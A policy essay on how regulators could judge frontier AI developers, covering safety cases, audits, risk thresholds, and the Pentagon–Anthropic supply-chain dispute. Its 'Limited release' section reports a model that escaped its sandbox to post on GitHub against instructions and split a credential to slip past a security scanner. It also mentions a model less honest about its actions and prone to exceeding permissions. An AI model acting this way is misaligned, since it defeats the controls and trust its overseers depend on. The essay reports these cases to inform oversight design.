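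Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommended safeguards, and the company's leadership could reject its advice. The vetoes are a real change, because a single safety chief who can stop a run has much more power than an adviser. However, everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, so the company still decides whether it has met its own burden of proof.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model. By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before its release to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes these stages. By then, OpenAI had also concluded that it should train frontier models without live internet access.

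Some critics think OpenAI still starts from the wrong presumption. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), Sean Heelan summarises the company's position as "the training must happen, and we will try to minimise incidents". He would expect a company to guarantee that it will not interfere with other businesses, and to train only if it can keep that guarantee. A strict guarantee might stop frontier training altogether, but Heelan's criticism exposes a gap in OpenAI's proposal, which does not say how strong a safety case must be before a run may continue.

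### Audits and the developer's record

Auditors can check whether a company does what its safety case describes by reading its records, interviewing its staff and attacking its systems. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws and at first thought attackers could not use them. CAISI then combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time.

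As with hacking tests, a clean result proves less than a discovered weakness, because CAISI might have stopped after its first conclusion. A company with an undemanding safety framework could also easily pass the yearly audit of procedures in OpenAI's plan for federal law, because, as the Institute for Security and Technology observes, the audit would test whether a developer had followed its own framework.

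Incident records show what has already gone wrong. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. But a count of incidents depends on how hard a company looks. If Larkfield logs everything its agents do and reports 80 incidents, while a rival keeps no logs and reports none, Larkfield may well be the safer company. A regulator should therefore inspect the logging before comparing the counts. It also needs a workable definition of an incident. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and the Institute for Security and Technology found that four years later officials had still not settled which attacks companies must report.

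Honest reporting is harder to judge. When DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, the accompanying report mentioned no safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* notes that the company might have run tests without publishing the results, and that outsiders could not find out. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company said it dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* gives both accounts, and a regulator without access to the investigation could not choose between them.

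A regulator can check narrower facts, such as whether Larkfield's staff have a protected way to contact officials, whether the company met its reporting deadlines and whether its published results match its internal ones. Employee testimony can help, especially from someone like David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned over its approach to safety.

The best evidence that a company is willing to stop is what it has already given up. In August 2026, OpenAI kept many Astra workloads paused until they met stricter security rules. In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than its predecessor about its own actions and more likely to exceed its permissions. These decisions cost money, so they are better evidence than a promise. They do not show what OpenAI would do if a rival were about to overtake it. 80,000 Hours notes that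 the company's policy lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

Larkfield has no such history. The regulator could order it to halt a training run without warning and time how long it takes, but this would test only its ability to stop. A new company will always have less evidence of its character than an old one, and refusing it for that reason would protect the incumbents.

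### Risk thresholds and expert judgement

This evidence is easier to use if the regulator has decided how much risk is too much. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) propose how to set such limits for eight kinds of risk, including weapons, cyberattacks, deception and discrimination. They recommend estimating how likely and how severe a harm would be, comparing the model with a suitable base case, and leaving a margin of safety for errors in the estimate.

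For example, a regulator might decide that no model may double a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task. If the best studies could be wrong by a third, it might act when the measured increase reached 50 per cent. The choice of baseline matters as much as the threshold. Larkfield's model might appear to help a great deal when its users are compared with novices who have only a library, but add almost nothing when they are compared with novices who already use a freely available model.

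Raman and colleagues want thresholds that are "good, not perfect", and would err on the side of safety when data are scarce. They also acknowledge that estimates for rare catastrophes can span a very wide range. A threshold therefore defines what Larkfield must show, but someone still has to judge whether Larkfield has shown it. For example, the limit might be one in 100,000 when the estimated chance of a disaster lies somewhere between one in 1,000 and one in a million.

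In June 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for models that could significantly help people create novel chemical or biological weapons. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the safety report released with the models, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

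These two conclusions can both be true, because a model may help a capable team with known methods without helping it invent a new weapon. No benchmark marks the point where one kind of help becomes the other, so experts had to decide from indirect evidence, and another group might have decided differently.

The judgement would matter less if the same safeguards applied either way. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's ASL-3 protections should continue to apply to all its models, so a finding that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 did not leave it unprotected. Even so, Anthropic was judging its own product. A regulator could require the experts to give a probability, record any disagreement and state in advance which results would change their minds.

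### Limited release

A regulator can also let a developer release a model to a few people and watch what happens. In 2026, OpenAI did this by giving its own staff a model that could work alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's earlier tests had missed.

In one case, staff told the model to post its results from a public programming challenge only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The challenge's instructions told entrants to post on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the enclosed environment it was working in, and then posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model for using a login credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces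 and reassembled them later.

OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

This is good evidence that careful use can reveal what tests miss, but it also shows that even a limited release can leak. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other entrants had already seen the model's method and later used it. The leak did no harm because the method was a programming trick, but closing the submission afterwards would have been useless if it had contained instructions for a weapon.

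Monitoring also works only where a company applies it. OpenAI said in August that its monitoring had focused mainly on internal use and frontier training runs, which it had considered the riskiest, but the attack on Hugging Face came from an evaluation.

### Three rules for missing evidence

Suppose Larkfield now wants to sell a service in which hundreds of copies of its model work together on a customer's computers. The model passes every available test, but those tests cover only one copy at a time. Nobody knows what the copies might do as a group, and there is no accepted way to measure it. The law needs a rule for cases like this, where the relevant evidence doesn't exist.

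| Rule | What Larkfield may do | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Silence admits | Sell the service to everyone | Customers and outsiders, if the service is dangerous |
| Silence refuses | Wait until it can produce acceptable evidence | Larkfield and its would-be customers, if the service is safe |
| Silence allows limited, expiring permission | Sell to 20 customers for six months | Those customers and outsiders, on a smaller scale; Larkfield may also lose its permission |

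OpenAI's June 2026 plan for federal law follows the first rule. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, but it could only recommend changes. If it missed a legal deadline, for whatever reason, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the rule would restrain developers least when the agency was busiest. A House draft implied funding of about $100 million a year, and the institute expects the main difficulty will be hiring experts, because AI companies can pay them more.

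Dean Ball, who joined Ramakrishnan in arguing for regulating companies instead of models, called the plan reasonable in comments that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* (2026). He thought that leaving mostly unclassified tests to a civilian agency would keep the tests from becoming a licensing system. The deadline also protects developers from an agency that delays a decision indefinitely. But it would shift risk to the public, since an unfinished evaluation would have the same legal effect as a good result.

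OpenAI proposes the opposite rule for the government's own computers. Federal agencies could not use a frontier system on them unless it had gone through a recognised safety evaluation. An agency can often choose another supplier, so wrongly refusing a system does it relatively little harm, whereas a company shut out of the whole market could fail. That may justify the difference for ordinary risks, but it is less convincing for a catastrophe, which would affect the public whether or not an agency had bought the model.

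If the regulator's failure to answer counts as a refusal, Larkfield has a strong reason to pay for research into groups of agents. But the research may fail, and Larkfield may run out of money while it waits for a method that its competitors need just as much. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests replacing OpenAI's automatic permission with a time-limited extension of the review. An extension would work well if an evaluator was merely late, but it would help much less if no method existed, because the regulator might know no more at the end than before.

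Limited permission could produce some of the missing evidence. The regulator might let Larkfield serve 20 customers for six months, on condition that it logs every message between the agents, keeps the weights private and can shut the service down within minutes. The permission would then expire unless Larkfield had produced enough evidence to justify renewing it. Unlike ordinary permission, which continues until the regulator stops it, this permission would end if the regulator took no action.

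A trial without serious failures would not rule out a failure rate that is too high for a larger service. Twenty customers for 26 weeks give 520 customer-weeks, so a common statistical rule would put the highest plausible failure rate at about 3 divided by 520, or 0.6 per cent per customer per week. With 1,000 customers, that rate would mean nearly six serious failures a week. Another six months without serious failures, this time with 200 customers, would reduce the limit roughly tenfold. Larkfield should therefore expand in stages, and the regulator should not treat the first renewal as proof that the service is safe for everyone. The calculation holds only if Larkfield notices its failures and serving more customers does not cause new kinds of failure.

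Where no benchmark exists, the right rule depends on what could go wrong. Limited permission suits failures that are likely to show early and that someone can contain. It does not suit a model that might help create an epidemic, since one bad customer would be enough, or the publication of weights, which cannot be undone when the permission expires. In those cases, the lack of a benchmark should lead to refusal, at least if there is some specific reason for concern. If the risk is small, such as occasional rude replies, the developer should be admitted without a trial, because even a limited one would be more trouble than it was worth.

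### Keeping judgement from becoming vague

Someone who prefers benchmarks could object that this would allow vague criteria again. A benchmark at least produces a number, while two officials can disagree about whether a safety case is convincing. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's latest policy. The policy relies on a "strong argument" for safety and the company can change it at any time, so he thinks it rests mainly on trust.

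The objection is strongest against criteria about the developer's own qualities. If a law let officials refuse Larkfield because its safety culture seemed poor, they could refuse almost anyone. But leaving culture out also has a drawback. Robinson argued that better rules and laws would not be enough without a good safety culture, and Mowshowitz agrees in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (2026), because people determined to get around a rule can usually do so. An examiner should be able to use evidence of poor culture to decide where to look, for example by inspecting the logs of a team whose members keep resigning. Any refusal should be based on what the examiner finds there.

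Benchmarks also require judgement, because someone must choose the tasks, the harness and the pass mark. With a safety case, the regulator can limit judgement by setting the claims in advance and stating what would defeat each one. It can also publish its reasons and follow them in later cases. If it rejects Larkfield's case because planted attempts did not resemble real ones, it should reject a larger company's case for the same fault. This would still leave the regulator more discretion than a benchmark score does, but even a precise score is not useful if it comes from the wrong test.

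### Who qualifies the judges

Expert judgement depends on the quality of the experts, and few people can judge whether a frontier model is safe. California's AB 1405, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, takes a modest approach to this problem. Its 2025 text requires anyone who carries out an AI audit mandated by state law to enrol first with a state agency, which publishes information about the auditors and lets people report misconduct.

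A registry makes it easier to identify an auditor with a bad record, but it does not show that an auditor is competent, because auditors can enrol without passing a test. A firm that had audited hiring software for years could be listed beside a laboratory that specialises in deceptive models, and Larkfield might reasonably choose the cheaper one. To compare their skills, the state could give each auditor a model with a known hidden fault and check whether the auditor finds it.

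OpenAI's plan goes further by having CAISI set standards for outside assessors and certify them. The Institute for Security and Technology found that most of what this requires does not exist yet, including agreed methods for measuring self-improvement or loss of control, common audit standards and a sizeable pool of qualified assessors. CAISI would have to create all of these while also evaluating models. It would develop the methods with the companies it was evaluating, so those companies could influence what counted as dangerous.

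The institute asks why the government shouldn't do the assessments itself. Certified private assessors are useful when there are too many assessments for officials to handle, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government assessors would not depend on a developer's fees and could use classified information more easily. They would still need people who had worked at those developers, so the institute wants rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods before staff move between government and the developers.

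The terms of an assessment matter a lot even when the assessors are good, as the assessments OpenAI arranged in November 2026 show. OpenAI chose Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all specialise in testing or understanding AI models. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. It may report unfavourable findings, but it can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

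Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve the members of the assessment teams and choose which employees the teams talk to. Mowshowitz calls the assessors good choices, but says that none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Even a highly qualified assessor can reach a weak conclusion if the company decides what the assessor sees. A law would therefore have to give qualified assessors rights of access as well as a certificate.

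If Congress overrode the states' laws on the day a federal act took effect, developers would be free of the state rules before CAISI had a working test to replace them. The Institute for Security and Technology expects the methods and assessors to take years to build.

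## How each rule can be abused

Officials who can keep a company off the market can do so for bad reasons, such as punishing a critic or protecting a favoured competitor. Two American cases from 2026 have raised that suspicion. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic after the company refused some of the department's contract terms, and the White House began reviewing new models without publishing the standard they had to meet. The government defends both actions on national security grounds.

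### The quarrel over Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what followed. At first the Pentagon did not treat these terms as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

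That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Amodei told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI had enabled forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

The Pentagon held that the armed forces should decide which lawful operations to carry out, and that no supplier should have a veto. Officials also doubted that they could depend on Claude during a mission. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic had raised concerns about the model's use in an operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Amodei then assured the Pentagon that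 the company did not object to that use.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the military cannot do without it.

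Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. "This decision is final," he wrote. He signed the formal determination four days later.

### Two laws and two rulings

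Hegseth relied on two laws that give him similar powers but define a supply-chain risk differently: section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which covers the military's sensitive computer systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). A company excluded under FASCSA has 60 days after notice to petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore had to fight in two courts at once.

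| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add an unwanted function maliciously, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add an unwanted function maliciously, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld by two votes to one on 25 September |

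In California, Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic first had to show that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the government's measures. Hegseth had complained of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and the four-page memorandum justifying the designation objected to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures without that motive.

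The government argued that a silent refusal of its terms would have posed the same risk. Lin was not persuaded, partly because Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone finding a risk in them. The government had also abandoned its main technical claim, that Anthropic had a back door into Claude after the military installed it. Its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Their remaining argument was that the Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic, largely because of what the company had said in public.

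Lin also ruled that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252 and that the Pentagon had not followed the required procedure. The section allows an exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Hegseth declared that none were, but nothing in the government's record showed that the Pentagon had considered any. She did not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic and said it could choose any AI supplier it liked.

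Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues against Lin's decision on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He agrees that invoking "national security" should not end a court's review, and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face if a supplier they depend on keeps control over lawful military uses of its product.

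The D.C. Circuit gave that uncertainty much more weight. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. Anthropic deliberately changes what Claude will do by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that was enough under FASCSA. Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". He thought Lin had reasonably found no hostile motive, but that only section 3252 required one, because it refers to an adversary.

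The majority relied on a fairly remote risk. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. They also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests. Lin had described one of these, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Such opacity is a good reason for caution with any language model, so it doesn't distinguish Anthropic's from a competitor's.

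The two courts also disagreed about motive. The majority saw a dispute over contract terms, and noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing a deal after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the continuing talks. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the determination, the official who had written the memorandum emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. I think the email fits a contract dispute better than a fear of sabotage, so it supports the government's account of its motive but weakens its claim that Claude was too dangerous to keep.

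Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so cover only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that otherwise the government could designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction that officials disliked.

Her warning seems justified, even if the majority read the statute correctly. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could apparently designate any of them. National Law Review adds that the definition might cover an ordinary software company, since such a company can cut off customers who do not pay. Officials can use a law that covers nearly everyone to exclude the companies they choose, for reasons that are not in the law.

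The Pentagon's best answer is that cancelling its own contract would have left Claude inside products it buys from other companies. The majority accepted that examining every use separately would be slow, expensive and uncertain, and that Hegseth could reasonably prefer a "clean break". This justifies removing Claude from defence work, but it does not explain why a defence contractor should stop using Claude to run its civilian business, as Hegseth's announcement required.

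### What remains in force

The FASCSA designation still stands, so contractors must keep Claude out of covered defence work and may have to certify that they have, according to the National Law Review. Lin's permanent injunction blocks the other designation and Hegseth's wider ban. The government's lawyers had already retreated from the wider ban. They told Lin's court that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports.

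The announcement hurt Anthropic before any court had ruled. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in non-military work for the FDA. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures stood. The D.C. Circuit was sceptical about the harm to Anthropic's reputation, because the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion.

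On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same judges or the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed decisions in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

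### A voluntary review with a secret standard

Executive Order 14409 guards against abuse by letting developers choose whether to take part. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, explains why this may protect them less than it appears to. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is "covered", using a classified threshold, and can do so even if the developer never asked. The order gives the developer no right that a court could enforce.

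Tillipman also shows how the government could make the review compulsory without a licensing law. The presidential memorandum that followed the order directs defence and intelligence agencies, where the law allows, to end contracts with companies that show a pattern of acting against its AI policies. An agency could also give bidders extra credit for submitting their models for review, and later refuse bids from those that had not. FedRAMP, a scheme for checking the security of cloud services, similarly began as guidance to agencies, then became a practical condition of selling to them, and was eventually written into a statute. Every frontier developer wants government business and had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

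The government's toughest action that summer was to impose export controls in June, which it did without using the order. The controls led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the shutdown lasted 19 days. Customers lost the service without warning, and the government had published neither the criteria for the shutdown nor a way for Anthropic to end it.

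Strictly speaking, this was a power to stop a model already on sale. But officials could use it without first proving a danger to a judge, and the company then had to satisfy them before it could sell the model again.

A secret list of approved companies can reward some companies even if officials never punish anyone. Before GPT-5.6's general release, OpenAI offered it only to a small group of American companies for about two weeks, at the government's request. De Mooy puts the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 and notes that nobody has published how officials chose them. A bank on the list could use the model to find flaws in its systems before its competitors could.

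### What a developer could not find out

Dean Ball, who formerly wrote about AI policy for the Trump White House, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the order created a licensing system in practice. He says nobody, including the government, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. Officials had not decided which safeguards would make them comfortable with a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, so he expected them to refuse every request for a general release.

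That prediction was too pessimistic, because both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 soon became widely available. But outsiders could not tell what had changed the officials' minds, so the next developer could learn nothing from the two decisions. Ball also doubted that the government could write a good standard soon. He said it had few people with frontier AI experience and had dismissed a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him.

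Ball points out that delay is costly because developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the first few months after release. If that period is three months, a 19-day shutdown uses up about a fifth of it. He adds that developers improve their safeguards by watching how large numbers of people use a model, which they cannot do while it is off the market. Ball is not neutral in either case. He joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and his essay opens with a notice that it does not represent OpenAI's views.

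He nevertheless considers the government's fears about frontier models legitimate, and he had raised the same dangers himself while working at the White House. A staged release of a model that finds software flaws gives the companies that run power grids and banks time to repair their systems before attackers can use it. Officials also faced this problem before any standard existed. If they had waited to write one, attackers might have had the models for months. A temporary restriction on a model that stays on its developer's computers is also fairly easy to reverse.

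These are good reasons for an emergency measure in June, but much weaker ones for having no public standard in the autumn. The order required the framework by 1 August, and De Mooy reports that the White House then said it would keep the framework secret. It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner asks which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to see it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so if the framework stopped such sharing, it would remove one of the few outside checks on the American government's own tests.

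CAISI could have provided some of the missing information. It had completed more than 40 assessments of AI models by May. Tillipman cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that, about a week after Trump signed the order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing them.

### An exclusion leaves a record

Anthropic knew for months that the Pentagon objected to its two restrictions, but Hegseth first warned it of a supply-chain risk designation only three days before his deadline. The developers of the new models had no published standard to meet. The reviews of those models look more like improvisation than revenge against Anthropic. Anthropic lost its defence business in March and its best models in June, but officials also restricted GPT-5.6, even though its developer, OpenAI, had made a deal with the Pentagon just as Anthropic lost its own. Without written reasons, nobody outside the government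 can be sure of the motive.

The exclusion was harsher in some respects, since it named one American company as a threat and had no end date. But Hegseth had to sign a determination under each law and give the courts a record of his reasons. Lin could compare the four-page memorandum with the emails and find that it did not support the designation. OpenAI only agreed to a request, so there may be no decision for a judge to examine. An official who wanted to pressure a developer without attracting attention would probably find a secret qualification rule more useful than an exclusion list.

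The FASCSA designation applies to defence work and leaves Anthropic free to sell Claude to the public, whereas the Fable 5 order deprived every customer of the model. If officials misuse a qualification rule that covers the whole market, a company such as Larkfield may have no customers left.

### Limits on official discretion

A published threshold is the most obvious protection. De Mooy points out that the government has long published which products its export rules cover, for example by the bit length of their encryption, while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could likewise publish a rule that any AI model able to break into a defended company network by itself needs a review, and keep the test networks secret. Larkfield could then predict before training ended whether its model would need one. This would prevent false blocks that depend on an official's mood. It would also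 make false passes through favouritism easier to spot, because a competitor could ask why a similar model had avoided review.

The threshold has to be narrow as well as public. Anyone could read FASCSA's definition, but few companies would have guessed that it covered a model trained to refuse requests. The threshold also has to change as models improve. Ball thought that a standard published in June might be irrelevant by September, so a law should set dates for revising it.

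Deadlines prevent officials from wrongly blocking Larkfield by never answering it. The order allows a review of "up to thirty days", but De Mooy observes that the GPT-5.6 episode left it unclear when the period starts, what justifies an extension and what happens at the end. She wants the developer to be free to release the model when the review period ends, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and state their grounds.

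Such a deadline makes a false pass more likely, since AISI's staff may need longer just to check whether a model cheated. Officials should therefore be able to extend a review by a fixed period if they name the test they need to finish and the danger it concerns. If a release cannot be undone, as when weights are published, it should wait until the review is finished.

Written reasons protect against pretexts if officials write them before they act. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief by 17 former officials, who argued that the Pentagon reached its conclusion first and found the justification later. The dates partly support this argument, since the memorandum came three days after Hegseth's announcement. In court, the government also relied on a leaked message from Amodei to his staff that the press published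 only after Hegseth signed the determination. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it did not receive the determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

Giving reasons also helps when officials act honestly. If they tell Larkfield that its model failed because it obtained a password during a test, the company can fix the fault or show that the test had leaked the password. De Mooy would limit officials to a few outcomes, such as approval with conditions or a delay of fixed length, and require a written explanation for each, so they could no longer just hint informally that a company should wait.

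An appeal can correct an honest mistake more quickly than a lawsuit, but it should go to someone who did not make the original decision. The Pentagon reviewed its own designation of Anthropic and reaffirmed it on 3 June (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). De Mooy recommends an appeal to a different government authority. That would help if an NSA analyst had misread a test result, but less if the president had already announced what he wanted, since the second authority would usually answer to him too.

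An expiry date prevents a restriction from outlasting its reason. Neither the designation of Anthropic nor the ban on DeepSeek that Congress wrote into law has one. A restriction based on a model's hacking skill might expire after six months, because AISI found that open-weight models match that skill four to seven months later. Officials could renew it, but only by making their case again with current evidence. Approvals should expire too, since attackers may find a way around safeguards that looked adequate at first. De Mooy would apply the same idea to the whole framework and send it back to Congress if officials persistently failed to report on their work.

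Courts are the strongest protection when the president himself wants a company excluded, because federal judges do not work for him. But they can be slow. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, which was fast for a court but would have shortened a 19-day shutdown by only two days. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to reach its decision, and in April it refused to suspend the designation in the meantime. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's view that the designation posed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", whereas a suspension would have had judges managing military supplies during a war.

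A law could require a hearing within a few days of any order that stops a model. It could also require officials to record their informal requests to developers, and let courts review each request as a decision. Without such a rule, officials could avoid these safeguards by making informal requests instead of issuing orders.

According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says in its petition that the majority excused the Pentagon's procedural lapses because a proper process would not have changed Hegseth's decision. Under that reasoning, procedure would constrain the most determined officials least. Congress could prevent this by making an exclusion lapse if officials skip a required step, except in real emergencies. Of all these safeguards, I would prioritize a narrow definition and reasons written in advance, because an appeal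 or a court can do little without them.

### Secrecy and attackers

Some officials would object that openness helps attackers. A published test would show a dishonest developer which tasks to train its model to fail, and a detailed refusal could point hackers to an unrepaired flaw. Tillipman accepts much of this and expects that developers would game a benchmark almost immediately if the government revealed its prompts, attack methods or scoring rules.

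That justifies keeping the test's contents secret, but hardly the standard, the deadline or the result. Criminals already know that a model able to break into company networks is useful to them. AISI publicly described its Zero Energy network and named the models that defeated it, but kept the network itself private. Tillipman proposes a similar division for the United States, in which CAISI would publish the standards, approved outsiders would run many of the tests, and the NSA would add what it knows about threats in a confidential annex.

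A public threshold lets a developer aim just below it, which is another reason to review some low scorers at random. Officials can also tell the developer about a flaw immediately but wait to publish the details until the affected companies have fixed it.

The difficult case is when the reason is secret. Suppose an intercepted message shows that a foreign intelligence service has bribed someone at Larkfield to steal its weights. Showing the company the message would probably warn the thief. Officials could instead give Larkfield a summary and let a judge read the original in private, as American courts already do with some classified evidence. Larkfield would still have to argue without seeing all the evidence against it, and a judge who heard only one side might miss a mistake. Some mistaken blocks would remain even after a careful procedure, which is a reason to make restrictions based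 on secret evidence especially short.

Few cases involve a secret like that, and some information is safe to publish in every case. De Mooy wants yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. A report that officials reviewed 14 models, took 22 days on average and restricted two would not help a hacker. If it also named the developers, the public could see whether the government's critics waited longer than its supporters.
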